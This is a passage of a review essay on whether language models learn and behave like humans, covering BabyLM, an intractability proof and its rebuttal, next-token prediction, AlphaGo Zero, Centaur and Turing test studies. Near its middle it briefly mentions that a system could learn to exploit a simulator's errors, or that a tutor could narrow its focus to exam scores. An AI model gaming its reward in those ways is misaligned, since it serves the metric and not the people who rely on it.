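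Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning*, are more sceptical. In the studies they compare, models trained on realistic amounts and kinds of text generally do worse than people on syntax tests. The contest also allows more training than its word limit suggests. A model may go through its text ten times, processing up to a billion words, and the first two contests set no limit on repetition. *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026) notes that the rules don't limit the amount of computing used.

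The training text is often unlike what a toddler hears. Bazin and colleagues calculate that speech addressed to children made up only about 10 per cent of the training data for the winner of the second contest. A third of the winner's data came from Cosmopedia, a collection written by another language model, so the winner benefited indirectly from the much larger body of text used to train that other model. The 2025 winner on the 10-million-word track used no speech addressed to children at all. Arranging the text from easy to hard, as parents roughly do, has not consistently helped.

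One of the studies in their comparison tested Chomsky's example. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues (2023) trained two kinds of network on under 10 million words of transcribed conversations with children, and both followed an incorrect rule based on word order more than the correct one. This supports Chomsky to the extent that these networks, with this much text, lacked a bias that children have, but it doesn't show that the bias is specific to grammar. Children also see what people are talking about and want things from them, whereas the networks had only transcripts.

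Even a successful BabyLM would leave the question of innateness open. *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) explains that when a model learns from so little text, its inductive bias dominates the result. That bias comes from the model's design, training method and starting values. If a network did learn English from 10 million words, a follower of Chomsky could fairly ask whether its designers had built in, through trial and error, what children inherit.

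#### Does evolution count as training?

Some people reply that comparing word counts is unfair, because a newborn's brain is already the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. On this view, pretraining corresponds to both evolution and childhood.

This argument has some merit, but evolution can't have passed down anything like a trained model. The human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or roughly 750 megabytes for the entire body. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The genome is too small to specify the strength of every connection in a brain, though it can encode a rough wiring plan and good rules for learning. Turing likewise compared heredity to the structure of his child program. Evolution is more like engineers trying out new network designs than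 like training a model on web pages.

Another reply is to count everything a child perceives as data. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have taken in about fifty times as much data as the text used to train the largest language models of the time. But much of this visual data is repetitive, and children born blind still learn to talk well, so vision probably doesn't make up for how few words children hear compared with what the models are trained on.

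The gap in efficiency therefore seems real, and it counts against the idea that current models learn as children do. It matters less for competence, because engineers have trillions of words to train models on. But it is a serious handicap where examples are scarce, as in a new field of research or the life of one individual. A child also proves that learning from far less data is physically possible. Engineers can aim to match that, but they can't infer from this how long that will take.

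### A theorem against learning

The boldest argument against step 2 is a mathematical proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024). The researchers accept that thinking may be computation, but set out to prove that creating a humanlike mind by learning from data is *intractable*. A problem is tractable if some method solves it in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an intractable problem, modest increases in size soon make the time needed too long for any computer.

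Their imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D. Each pairs a situation with something a person might do in it, and none contains errors. She may use any learning method, present or future, and has to find a program A, no longer than her computer's memory allows, that satisfies

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation drawn from D, and n is the length of its description in bits. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might show in situation s. If 5 behaviours out of 100 would be human, a random choice succeeds 5 per cent of the time, and A must beat that by a margin ε(n). The margin may be tiny, but it can't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. Dr. Ingenia only needs to succeed with a probability that is not negligible.

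The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. Someone supplies samples of strings of bits, each labelled 0 or 1, and guarantees that one of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program predicts them appreciably better than a coin. The task is to say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, given assumptions that most computer scientists accept but nobody had proved. The argument then runs:

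1. Suppose a fast method M solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any Perfect-vs-Chance puzzle, treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and run M on them.
3. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If that program beats chance, a pattern exists. If it doesn't, there is none.
5. M has now solved Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is impossible, so M cannot exist.

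Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system built in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind, or even a substantial part of one, such as language. They call existing systems "decoys" that look human only until someone tests them rigorously. They think the real task is even harder than the one in their theorem, which assumes that Dr. Ingenia has perfect data and a very low pass mark.

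Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, locates the mistake in step 2 of the proof. M was supposed to learn from examples of *human behaviour*, but the proof assumes it can also learn from examples of an arbitrary puzzle. D changes from the distribution of what people do to any distribution that a computer can efficiently sample. Van Rooij and colleagues have therefore proved only that no fast method learns *every* such distribution. Computer scientists had known for decades that some functions are easy to compute but not to learn. For example, a cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that examples don't help anyone predict the next output.

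Guerzhoy shows that the argument, if it worked, would also prove false claims. The mathematics is not specific to people, so one could replace "human behaviour" with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and conclude that no machine can learn to classify them. Neural networks have been doing so since 2012. The same reasoning would imply that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

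Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that an arbitrary distribution lacks. People's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly obey a grammar. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), treats the discovery of such structure as the common principle behind modern machine learning. For example, almost all possible images look like static, and a network can learn about photographs because they are a tiny, orderly subset of those images.

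To repair the theorem's proof, someone would have to describe the distribution of human behaviour mathematically and show that this particular distribution is hard to learn. A defender could argue that human behaviour must contain unlearnable parts because people can carry out almost any procedure, including one that scrambles messages. Guerzhoy grants that nobody can learn to predict the output of a person who encrypts messages with a secret, random key. But no human observer could predict it either, so a machine could be humanlike without doing so. People also do such work on paper, and the problem is easier for a learner that sees the intermediate steps.

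The objection seems decisive against the proof. The proof is also limited in scope, because Dr. Ingenia learns only from samples of what people do. The chess program Leela taught itself without human games, and a theorem about copying human behaviour would not rule out reaching human competence that way.

Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human behaviour is learnable, and he allows that nobody may ever find the right inductive biases, even if they exist. A child's biases are good enough for the task, but they come from evolution, and the theorem's supporters can reasonably ask how anyone would find a substitute. In image recognition, engineers found one by imitating a feature of the visual cortex. They built networks that search every part of a picture for the same patterns, and this bias helped make ImageNet learnable with the computers of 2012.

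## What a model learns from predicting human writing, and whether it stops at human level

Pretraining reliably lowers a language model's loss on human text, but people disagree about what a low loss shows. Optimists think a model can predict text well only by learning about the people and events behind it. Sceptics answer that such a model can at best copy the writers, so it would stop at the human level.

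### What good prediction demands

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made the optimists' case in a conversation with Jensen Huang of NVIDIA, transcribed as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023). He calls text "a projection of the world" and thinks that a network must represent whatever produced the text to predict it accurately. His example is a long detective novel, full of clues, in which the detective is about to name the murderer on the last page. To predict the next word well, a reader has to have followed the plot and worked out who did it.

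He also describes an early OpenAI experiment in which researchers trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of the network's units came to track whether the review was favourable. The researchers had not given the network this information, but a reviewer's mood helps to predict the words.

How much a model still has to learn depends on how much of its loss it can get rid of. Cross-entropy loss has two parts, which *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* sets out in an equation. In words:

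average loss = entropy of the human text + divergence of the model from it

Entropy is the uncertainty that would remain even if a predictor knew exactly how often people continue a given text in each possible way. Divergence is the extra loss a model incurs because its probabilities differ from those frequencies. Suppose people end a certain sentence with "tea" half the time and "coffee" half the time, and a model gives "tea" 25 per cent and "coffee" 75 per cent. Its average loss is

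½ × (−log₂ 0.25) + ½ × (−log₂ 0.75) ≈ ½ × 2 + ½ × 0.415 ≈ 1.21 bits

A model with the right probabilities would still have a loss of 1 bit, so training can remove only the other 0.21 bits, which are the divergence. For real text, engineers can measure the total loss, but nobody knows exactly how much of it is divergence. This is a problem for forecasters who use the divergence to estimate how much computation it would take to imitate human writing.

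The essayist Gwern Branwen described in *Scaling hypothesis* (2020) what a network learns as its loss falls. Guessing characters at random gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, learning spelling and punctuation to 3 or 4, and learning associations between words to a little under 3. At around 2 bits, the model's sentences start to make sense. Further gains are tiny because the remaining mistakes are rare. Guessing whether Janelle is "he" or "she" adds one bit of loss over a sentence of about seventy characters, or less than 0.02 bits per character. Missing that someone in the story has died adds far less to the average loss. Gwern concludes that the last bits require the deepest learning, since a model that already predicts spelling and grammar well can improve only by learning about causes, motives and logic.

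But the loss gives these deep bits no extra weight. If the detective novel has six equally likely suspects, a model that guesses has a loss of 2.6 bits on the murderer's name, and a model that is 90 per cent sure of the right one has a loss of 0.15. Over a novel of 100,000 tokens, that improvement lowers the average loss by about 0.00002 bits per token. A model might gain as much by getting slightly better at predicting the author's commas. Sutskever's example shows that *perfect* prediction would take reasoning, but a model could reach a merely low loss in other ways. Gwern similarly concedes that although a model with a low enough loss would have to be intelligent, getting there might take more text than exists.

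### Predicting a writer and being one

Text records thought but leaves most of the thinking out. A published proof seldom includes the failed attempts, and a novelist may choose the murderer before writing the first page but reveal the choice only at the end. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, found that a model trained on finished answers can fail to learn even very simple planning.

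In "The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction", Bachmann and Nagarajan made maps in which several separate paths lead away from a central point, and trained networks to write out the path from the centre to a given goal. The easy solution is to start at the goal, trace the path back and reverse it. During training, though, the network is shown the correct path so far each time it predicts a point. From the second step on, it can ignore the goal and just look up which point follows the previous one. Once it has learned this shortcut, the training signal that could have taught it to look ahead is mostly gone, and the first step, which requires looking ahead, becomes very hard to learn. Both network designs they tested, including the transformer, failed on new maps of the same kind as the training maps.

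This is a more serious problem than the familiar one of accumulating errors. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each token, a 200-token answer has an 87 per cent chance of containing a mistake, but a model that predicts well at each step could check its work and go back. Going back would not help a network that never learned to choose the first step. In some settings, Bachmann and Nagarajan solved the problem by training networks to predict several tokens at once without showing them the path so far. Training text that included the backward search should also have helped, because every step would then have been a simple lookup.

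Prediction can also be harder than writing. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two primes and then the primes themselves. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a model reading from left to right has to factor the product to predict the primes. Similarly, scientists can report an experiment's results after seeing them, but a model has to know how nature behaves to predict them. Yudkowsky compares a good predictor to an actress who can reproduce a person's mistakes on cue without necessarily being as prone to mistakes herself. Because the model's task is different from a human's and harder, he thinks it would be surprising if models ended up thinking as people do.

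Reviewers of his post dispute how far this goes. They mostly accept that the training objective keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level, so the objective itself imposes no ceiling there. But the difficulty of a task doesn't show how well a particular system will do at it. A model that cannot factor large numbers simply incurs the loss and improves elsewhere. (The entropy of those primes is zero, since they follow with certainty from the product, so even "avoidable" loss may be out of reach for a model with limited computing.)

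We also can't infer how a model carries out the tasks from the difference between them. A programmer can predict what a short program will print without doing anything like what the computer does, so good prediction doesn't require copying the process. But when people write out their steps, as in a worked arithmetic problem, repeating those steps may take less computation than any other way of predicting the answer.

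#### People at the prediction game

In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) had 60 people guess each token in pieces of web text before seeing it. They were right on 29 per cent of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56 per cent of the time. A model with 125 million parameters, less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, beat every player. Practice made little difference, since the seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each still scored between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliarity with tokens may explain some of the gap, because it narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole words.

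Models are trained to give good probabilities, which is a different skill from naming the most likely token. To test this skill in a second game, the researchers showed 54 people two candidate tokens and asked how likely each was to be the real one. They estimated the players' loss from 1,640 of these comparisons, and it was higher than that of the smallest GPT-2, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. This result is weaker than the first because people are bad at stating probabilities and some players found the scoring hard to understand.

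People nonetheless wrote far more coherently than GPT-2 did. A writer needs only one sensible continuation, but a predictor has to assign a probability to every plausible one, including names and spellings whose absence no reader would notice. The result also undermines a benchmark that Gwern used. He put human performance at about 0.7 bits per character, well ahead of the models of 2020, and asked how anyone could deny that a model understood text if it predicted every string as well as a person. If Shlegeris and colleagues are right, small models were already ahead on average. That doesn't mean they matched people on every string, because a model can do better overall by knowing more names and stock phrases while doing worse on the few tokens that depend on reasoning.

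#### "Am I just GPT-2?"

The contrast between thinking and predicting may be a mistake. In *What's Your Cognitive Algorithm?*, Raymond Arnold asked "Am I just GPT-2?" after observing how his own thoughts followed one another. He found that he mostly moved from one idea to an associated one and carried on if it seemed good enough. He tested this on a puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $2.25 together and the bat costs $2 more than the ball. He immediately thought that the ball cost 25 cents, but suspected this was wrong, remembered that the problem called for algebra, and got 12.5 cents through steps that were also mostly habit.

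Arnold thought GPT-2 lacked the suspicion that a line of thought might be sloppy, because nothing in its training would later punish it for a sloppy one or reward it for a good one. Two mathematicians he consulted thought more was missing, since students who string together mathematical phrases by association don't produce proofs. Introspection is weak evidence about how a brain works, and Arnold claims no expertise, but he had identified a gap that reinforcement learning could fill.

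Scott Alexander's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, published on Astral Codex Ten, argues that the question confuses the level at which a language model predicts tokens with the level of what goes on inside it. Alexander holds that people are predictors at the first level too, because they predict what they will sense next. In his view, calling a model a predictor doesn't describe what goes on inside it, just as calling a person a predictor doesn't describe what they do when solving an equation.

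### Can a copy beat the original?

In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put to Sutskever the sceptics' objection that a model trained to predict what people write might match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight and wisdom would do. Even if no such person exists, the model might extrapolate from ordinary people. This assumes that models extrapolate well beyond their examples, and Sutskever has since become less confident that they do. In his second interview with Patel, *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

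Imitation does limit a model to human level in one sense. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) consider a model that learns from several experts, each equally likely to have supplied any given example. They prove that if the model reproduces the mixture of the experts' choices exactly, it cannot do better on average than the best of them, because its average score is the average of theirs. Such a model might still work faster than people or run as thousands of copies, but its individual decisions would be no better than theirs.

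#### Voting out the mistakes

The proof no longer applies once the model stops reproducing the mixture. Language models have a setting called *temperature*. At a temperature of 1, a model chooses each option as often as its probabilities suggest, and near 0 it almost always chooses the most likely one. Suppose that in some chess position every player has a 60 per cent chance of finding the best move and otherwise blunders. A model that copies the players faithfully also blunders 40 per cent of the time. A model that learned the same probabilities but always takes the most likely move plays the best one every time, because it is the move the players choose most often.

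Zhang and colleagues tested this with networks of 50 million parameters, which learned chess only from the written moves of online games, without the rules or a picture of the board. One network saw only games between players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The researchers rated each network on 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. With the temperature close to 0, the first two networks reached ratings of roughly 1450 to 1500. The first was about 450 points above the best player in its training data, and a player with that advantage would normally score over 90 per cent. Most of the improvement came from large gains in a small number of positions.

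The third network did not play better than the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of players rated 1500 and 2000. They also found less variety in the stronger group's moves, which fits this explanation. Voting removes only the errors that people don't share. Zhang and colleagues say their results give no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond those of a human expert.

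Voting can also combine knowledge that no single person has. Zhang and colleagues prove that if each expert answers well in one field and at random elsewhere, a model that picks the most likely answer can outperform all of them, because the random answers are spread out while the good ones agree. This is roughly why one model can answer questions about both tax law and kidney disease better than most lawyers or doctors could alone. But people don't answer at random outside their own field. Many share the same misconception, and they can outvote the few who know better unless something in the text shows that a specialist is writing.

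Sometimes the specialists are wrong too. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, point out that a system trained on the human thought of a thousand years ago might have reasoned about physics in religious terms. Taking the majority view could not have corrected this error, because nearly all the data contained it. People corrected it by testing ideas against the world.

### Search and reward

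A program that tries out moves and sees where they lead can also find things that its teachers missed. The clearest measurements come from AlphaGo, the program with which DeepMind beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Early versions, as DeepMind (2017) explains, first trained on thousands of human games. AlphaGo Zero used none and started from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, compared the versions on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75 per cent of the time:

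| Program | Human games in training | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | No | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | No | 5,185 |

Search adds more than 2,000 points to the same trained network. It also drives the training, in a loop:

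1. The network suggests moves and estimates who will win.
2. The program explores how the game might continue, and usually finds a stronger move than the network's first choice.
3. The program plays against itself in this way until the game ends.
4. Training adjusts the network to match the choices that search made and to predict the actual winner. The next search then starts from a better network.

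Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, the loss for one position is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

Here z is the result of the game (1 for a win, −1 for a loss), v is the network's forecast of that result, π is the probability the search gave each move, and p is the probability the network gave it. The second part is the same cross-entropy formula used to train language models. AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, but it imitates its own search, which always plays somewhat better than the network alone.

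Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted professional moves more accurately than the self-taught network did, but the self-taught network beat it within 24 hours. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. During training it rediscovered standard corner sequences and came to prefer variations that nobody had known.

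A more general version, AlphaZero, went from the bare rules to superhuman play in chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, in less than 24 hours, according to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017). Only the method is general, though. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi cannot play Go well. Self-play also needs an undisputed winner and exact rules, so that a program can work out what each move leads to. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that systems of this kind never moved from such closed problems to open-ended ones. Researchers largely turned to human text instead, which covers almost everything, but gave up self-play's ability to discover things that nobody had written down.

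#### From games to proofs

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks is an attempt to combine the two. A computer can verify every step of a proof written in a formal language, and a system that writes code can run it and see what happens. DeepMind's AlphaProof started from about 100,000 human-written formal proofs, then generated 100 million more by trial and error with a proof checker. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and Silver and Sutton say that its proofs were quite unlike those of human mathematicians.

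This kind of training supplies the check that Arnold found missing in GPT-2, because a chain of reasoning that ends in a wrong answer gets a low score. Human examples are then useful mainly to get the system started, since a system that never produces a valid proof gets no reward to learn from. Once some of its attempts succeed, the quality of those examples no longer limits how good it can become.

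A system that learns from scores is limited by whatever does the scoring. If people judge its answers, it can't learn a strategy whose merits they overlook, so Silver and Sutton want rewards that come from the consequences of its actions. A tutoring system could learn from its pupils' exam results, a health assistant from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a materials-design system from the measured strength of the materials it designs. They suggest letting users' feedback adjust how the system combines such signals, because a single number rarely captures what someone wants. For example, a tutor that learns only from exam results may prepare pupils very well for exams but neglect the rest of their education.

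Measured rewards can also be slow to arrive, because the system has to wait for the outcome being measured. A proof checker may respond in seconds, but advice about a patient's diet may take years to show its effect. Silver and Sutton propose a *world model*, a learned simulator that predicts what an action would lead to, so that a system can plan without waiting for each result. The rules of Go already provide a perfect simulator, but a simulated patient would have to be learned from data about real patients, and a system that practised on it could also learn to exploit its errors.

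## How closely models reproduce human behaviour

Training a model with rewards can make it outperform the people it learned from, but does not reward it for repeating their mistakes. Replicating human behaviour means reproducing those mistakes too, so it needs separate tests. Psychology experiments are suitable because they record the step-by-step choices of thousands of people in tasks where people often choose badly.

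### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) trained a language model called Centaur on such records. They transcribed 160 experiments into plain English, producing one document per participant with the instructions and everything that person saw and chose. The collection, Psych-101, covers 60,092 people and about 10.7 million choices. Many of these choices come from *bandit* tasks, in which a participant repeatedly picks between options with unknown payouts, like a row of slot machines.

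Centaur is built on Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta. Its developers froze the original parameters and added 0.15 per cent as many new ones. They computed the loss only on the tokens that recorded a participant's choice, so Centaur learned to predict those choices and not the wording of the experiments.

The main test used a tenth of the participants in each experiment, whose data had been held back from training. Centaur had to predict each choice from everything that came before it in that person's session. Its average loss was 0.44 in natural logarithms, which means it typically gave the choice the person made a probability of about 64 per cent (e^−0.44 ≈ 0.64). The equivalent figures were 56 per cent for the untuned Llama and 57 per cent for the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

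Binz and colleagues then changed the tasks. One test retold a familiar experiment about spaceships as a story about magic carpets. Another used a bandit task with three options, when Psych-101 had only tasks with two or with more than three. A third used logic questions based on the American law school entrance exam, a subject they had kept out of the training data. These are the losses, where lower is better:

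| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three options | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logic questions | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Guessing at random among three options would give a loss of 1.10, so the specialised model, which the team had fitted to a two-option task, barely transferred. Russ Poldrack, a Stanford cognitive scientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (*Scientists Use A.I. to Mimic the Mind, Warts and All*) that Centaur was the first model to do all these tasks "just like a human subject".

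#### Predicting a choice and making one

In all of these tests, Centaur could see what the person had done up to that point. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, explain why this matters. Suppose someone chooses the left-hand option fifty times, notices that it has stopped paying, and then chooses the right-hand one fifty times. After the first choice, a program that always predicts a repeat of the person's last choice would be wrong only once. If the same program made the choices itself, starting on the left, it would never switch. Namazova and colleagues add that the comparison put the specialised models at a disadvantage, because psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, but here each model had to use the same settings for everyone.

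Binz and colleagues had tested Centaur playing by itself in some tasks. On the horizon task, a bandit task in which participants get either one free choice or six, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. They also reported that it explored unfamiliar options about as much as people did. Namazova and colleagues ran the same task and disagree. People explore more when they have six choices left, since they will have time to use what they learn, but Centaur didn't show this effect in Namazova and colleagues' simulations. The teams used different measures, and different patterns of choices can produce similar total scores.

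In a task where the better option switched halfway through, Centaur adapted less than the untuned Llama, and in some runs it never switched. The benchmark for this task was a simple learning formula, not human data. Human data was available for the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, where participants must work out a hidden rule and notice when it changes. Centaur had not trained on this test, and it made many more errors than people, both by sticking to old rules and by dropping correct ones.

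Simulated participants may still be useful to psychologists. *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents design experiments, run each on 25 participants simulated by Centaur, and propose theories to explain the results. Based on tests against ten experiments with human participants, it reports that theories found this way can also apply to people.

### Does Centaur follow the instructions?

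A model might predict people's choices without using the task at all. People tend to repeat themselves or to alternate, and a model could exploit these habits. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested for this on the four tasks where Centaur had done best. They altered the text in three ways:

- They deleted the instructions but kept the description of each round.
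- They deleted everything except the participant's choices.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to choose J every time, whatever else the text contained.

Without the instructions, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. Given only the choices, it outperformed them on two. When instructed to always choose J, it still predicted the choices people had actually made. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

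The result with the bare choices is the strongest evidence of the three, because nothing in that text identifies the task. The descriptions of each round still contain a lot of information about it. In one task, they report how many points the participant would have earned by planting a tree. The order to choose J is also weaker evidence, because it is followed by a record of someone who keeps choosing other letters. Centaur is meant to predict that person's choices, and a good predictor would predict that they will keep ignoring the order. Centaur also did significantly better with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it was using at least some of what Liu and Ding removed.

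Xie and Zhu make a similar criticism in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. They also ran the opposite test, removing the history of choices but keeping the task, and found that Centaur did worse than the specialised models on some tasks.

A larger study partly supports Centaur's method. Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 and masked parts of the text across 27 experiments. In the crucial condition, they kept the layout and the choices but replaced what participants had seen, and the feedback they had received, with generic placeholders. This masking removed 75.7 per cent of what the models had gained from training and pushed them below chance, whereas a model that relied only on earlier choices would have lost nothing. Part of that fall probably reflects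 how unfamiliar the masked text was, since a model that merely lacked information could still have guessed at chance level. But the results don't fit the pure shortcut explanation, at least for the smaller models.

Oh and Gobet also found that model size hardly mattered for new participants in familiar experiments. A model with 0.6 billion parameters could match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur. On eighteen unfamiliar experiments, the larger models were clearly better, but only three of the fourteen tuned models beat the best model not tuned on human choices. Much of what the models learned from tuning was therefore specific to the kinds of experiment in the training data, a limit that the original tests had not made obvious.

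Other critics complain that Centaur lacks human limitations. Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at Bristol, and his colleagues argue in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that it behaves in wildly implausible ways when given simple manipulations or absurd instructions. According to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*, their tests found that its short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. Binz and colleagues had reported that people took longer over choices about which Centaur was more uncertain, so it can help estimate how hard people will find a choice. But that doesn't make its memory human, and a model that never forgets a long list of digits fails to imitate a person, even if it does well at gambling tasks.

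### Are newer models more like people?

Centaur was trained on the choices of experimental participants. Most language models learn from general text and are then trained further to be helpful assistants, and this second stage makes them less like people. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found this across model families and sizes, using Psych-201, a successor to Psych-101 with about 26 million responses from 208,000 participants (The Decoder, *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*). The gap has widened in newer generations, even though the pretrained models underneath keep getting closer to people.

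In *COGGYM*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied everyday judgement. They collected 258 experiments from 100 published papers, with questions such as how much blame someone deserves or where a moving object will end up. They gave these to 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026, ten times each, and compared the models' average answers with people's.

Their measure is R², the square of the correlation between the two sets of averages. The best models reached 0.59 on experiments with text, 0.58 on those with images and 0.43 on those with video. To find out how high a score was possible, Wu and colleagues randomly split the human participants into halves and compared them. After a correction for the smaller groups, this comparison gave an R² of 0.93 on text, 0.95 on images and 0.92 on video.

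Larger and newer models match people better, but among models with published parameters, the newer ones do so mostly because they are larger. Once Wu and colleagues took size into account, release date made no clear difference to R² on text or images, and only a small one on video. Models have also improved much more slowly at matching people than on tests of mathematics, science and coding over the same two years. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because training works best where a computer can check the answers, which it cannot do for a judgement about blame.

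Wu and colleagues found no sign that the models differ from people because they reason better. In the eleven experiments whose papers reported accuracy, people scored 79 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 73, a difference that chance could explain. Gemini also resembled people more in the experiments where it did better relative to them. Eleven experiments is a small sample, though, and most of the others have no correct answer. Faulty data is a less likely explanation, because when 521 new participants repeated fifteen of the experiments, their averages matched the original ones with an R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini.

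The human benchmark is a group average, which is far steadier than one person's answers. One ordinary participant might well match the group's averages less closely than the best models do. A low score on CogGym therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers would look out of place among individual people's. However, models give nearly the same answer each time they are asked the same question, whereas a group of people would disagree. Wu and colleagues had to ask the models to estimate the spread of human answers, because repeated sampling did not produce one.

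### Passing for a person

Turing predicted in 1950 that, in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of telling the machine from the person after five minutes of questions. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, reports a test of this length with 284 participants. In each round, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time, then judged which was the person.

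Interrogators picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it had a *persona prompt*, instructions to play a shy young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They picked it 36 per cent of the time when it had only basic instructions. The persona raised the rate for Llama 3.1 405B, a larger relative of the model behind Centaur, from 38 to 56 per cent. Interrogators also picked ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns the user's statements back into questions, 23 per cent of the time, which suggests that some of them did not ask probing questions.

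The persona prompt changed which of its abilities GPT-4.5 used, but didn't give it any new ones. The result reflects both the model's abilities and the knowledge of the prompt's designers, who had worked out what interrogators would take for human.

GPT-4.5's score of 73 per cent is also higher than a faithful copy of human behaviour would get. Interrogators had to choose between the machine and a real person, so they would pick a perfect copy as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 more often because it matched their idea of a person better than the real people did. A machine can win Turing's game this way without behaving as people do.

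Longer conversations make the game harder for the machine, because each reply is another chance to be identified. In *The Imitation Game according to Turing* (2025), Sharon Temtsin and colleagues set no time limit, and all but one of their participants correctly identified GPT-4 Turbo as the machine. GPT-4 Turbo is older than GPT-4.5, so the longer conversations may not explain the whole difference in results. Neither experiment shows how a current model with a good persona would do over an hour, let alone over weeks of correspondence.

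#### Giveaways in the details

Rmus, Hardy and colleagues gave 30 short psychological tasks to 97 people and to agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, 2026). The agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from people's on 13 of the tasks. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts cases into groups, to tell people from agents by *how* they had behaved, such as whether they chose an option again after it had earned a reward.

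On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier reached 0.88 on those 13 tasks, while one that used only the scores reached 0.55. Some of the difference between the agents and people may come from the setup, because the agents saw screenshots and returned commands, whereas people used a mouse and keyboard. Three of the four authors work for a company called Proof of Human, so they have a reason to want such tests to succeed.

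They compared Centaur with the same agents on three tasks that text can describe, including the card sorting test. Centaur's behaviour differed from people's by 0.44 standard deviations on average, while the agents' differed by 1.07 to 1.65. Other models, trained directly to match the human patterns, came within 0.22. On tasks they had not been trained on, the gap grew to 0.66, slightly larger than for models trained only on individual choices. Models can learn to remove almost any measured difference from human behaviour, but so far they have to learn this again for each new task.

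### One person at a time

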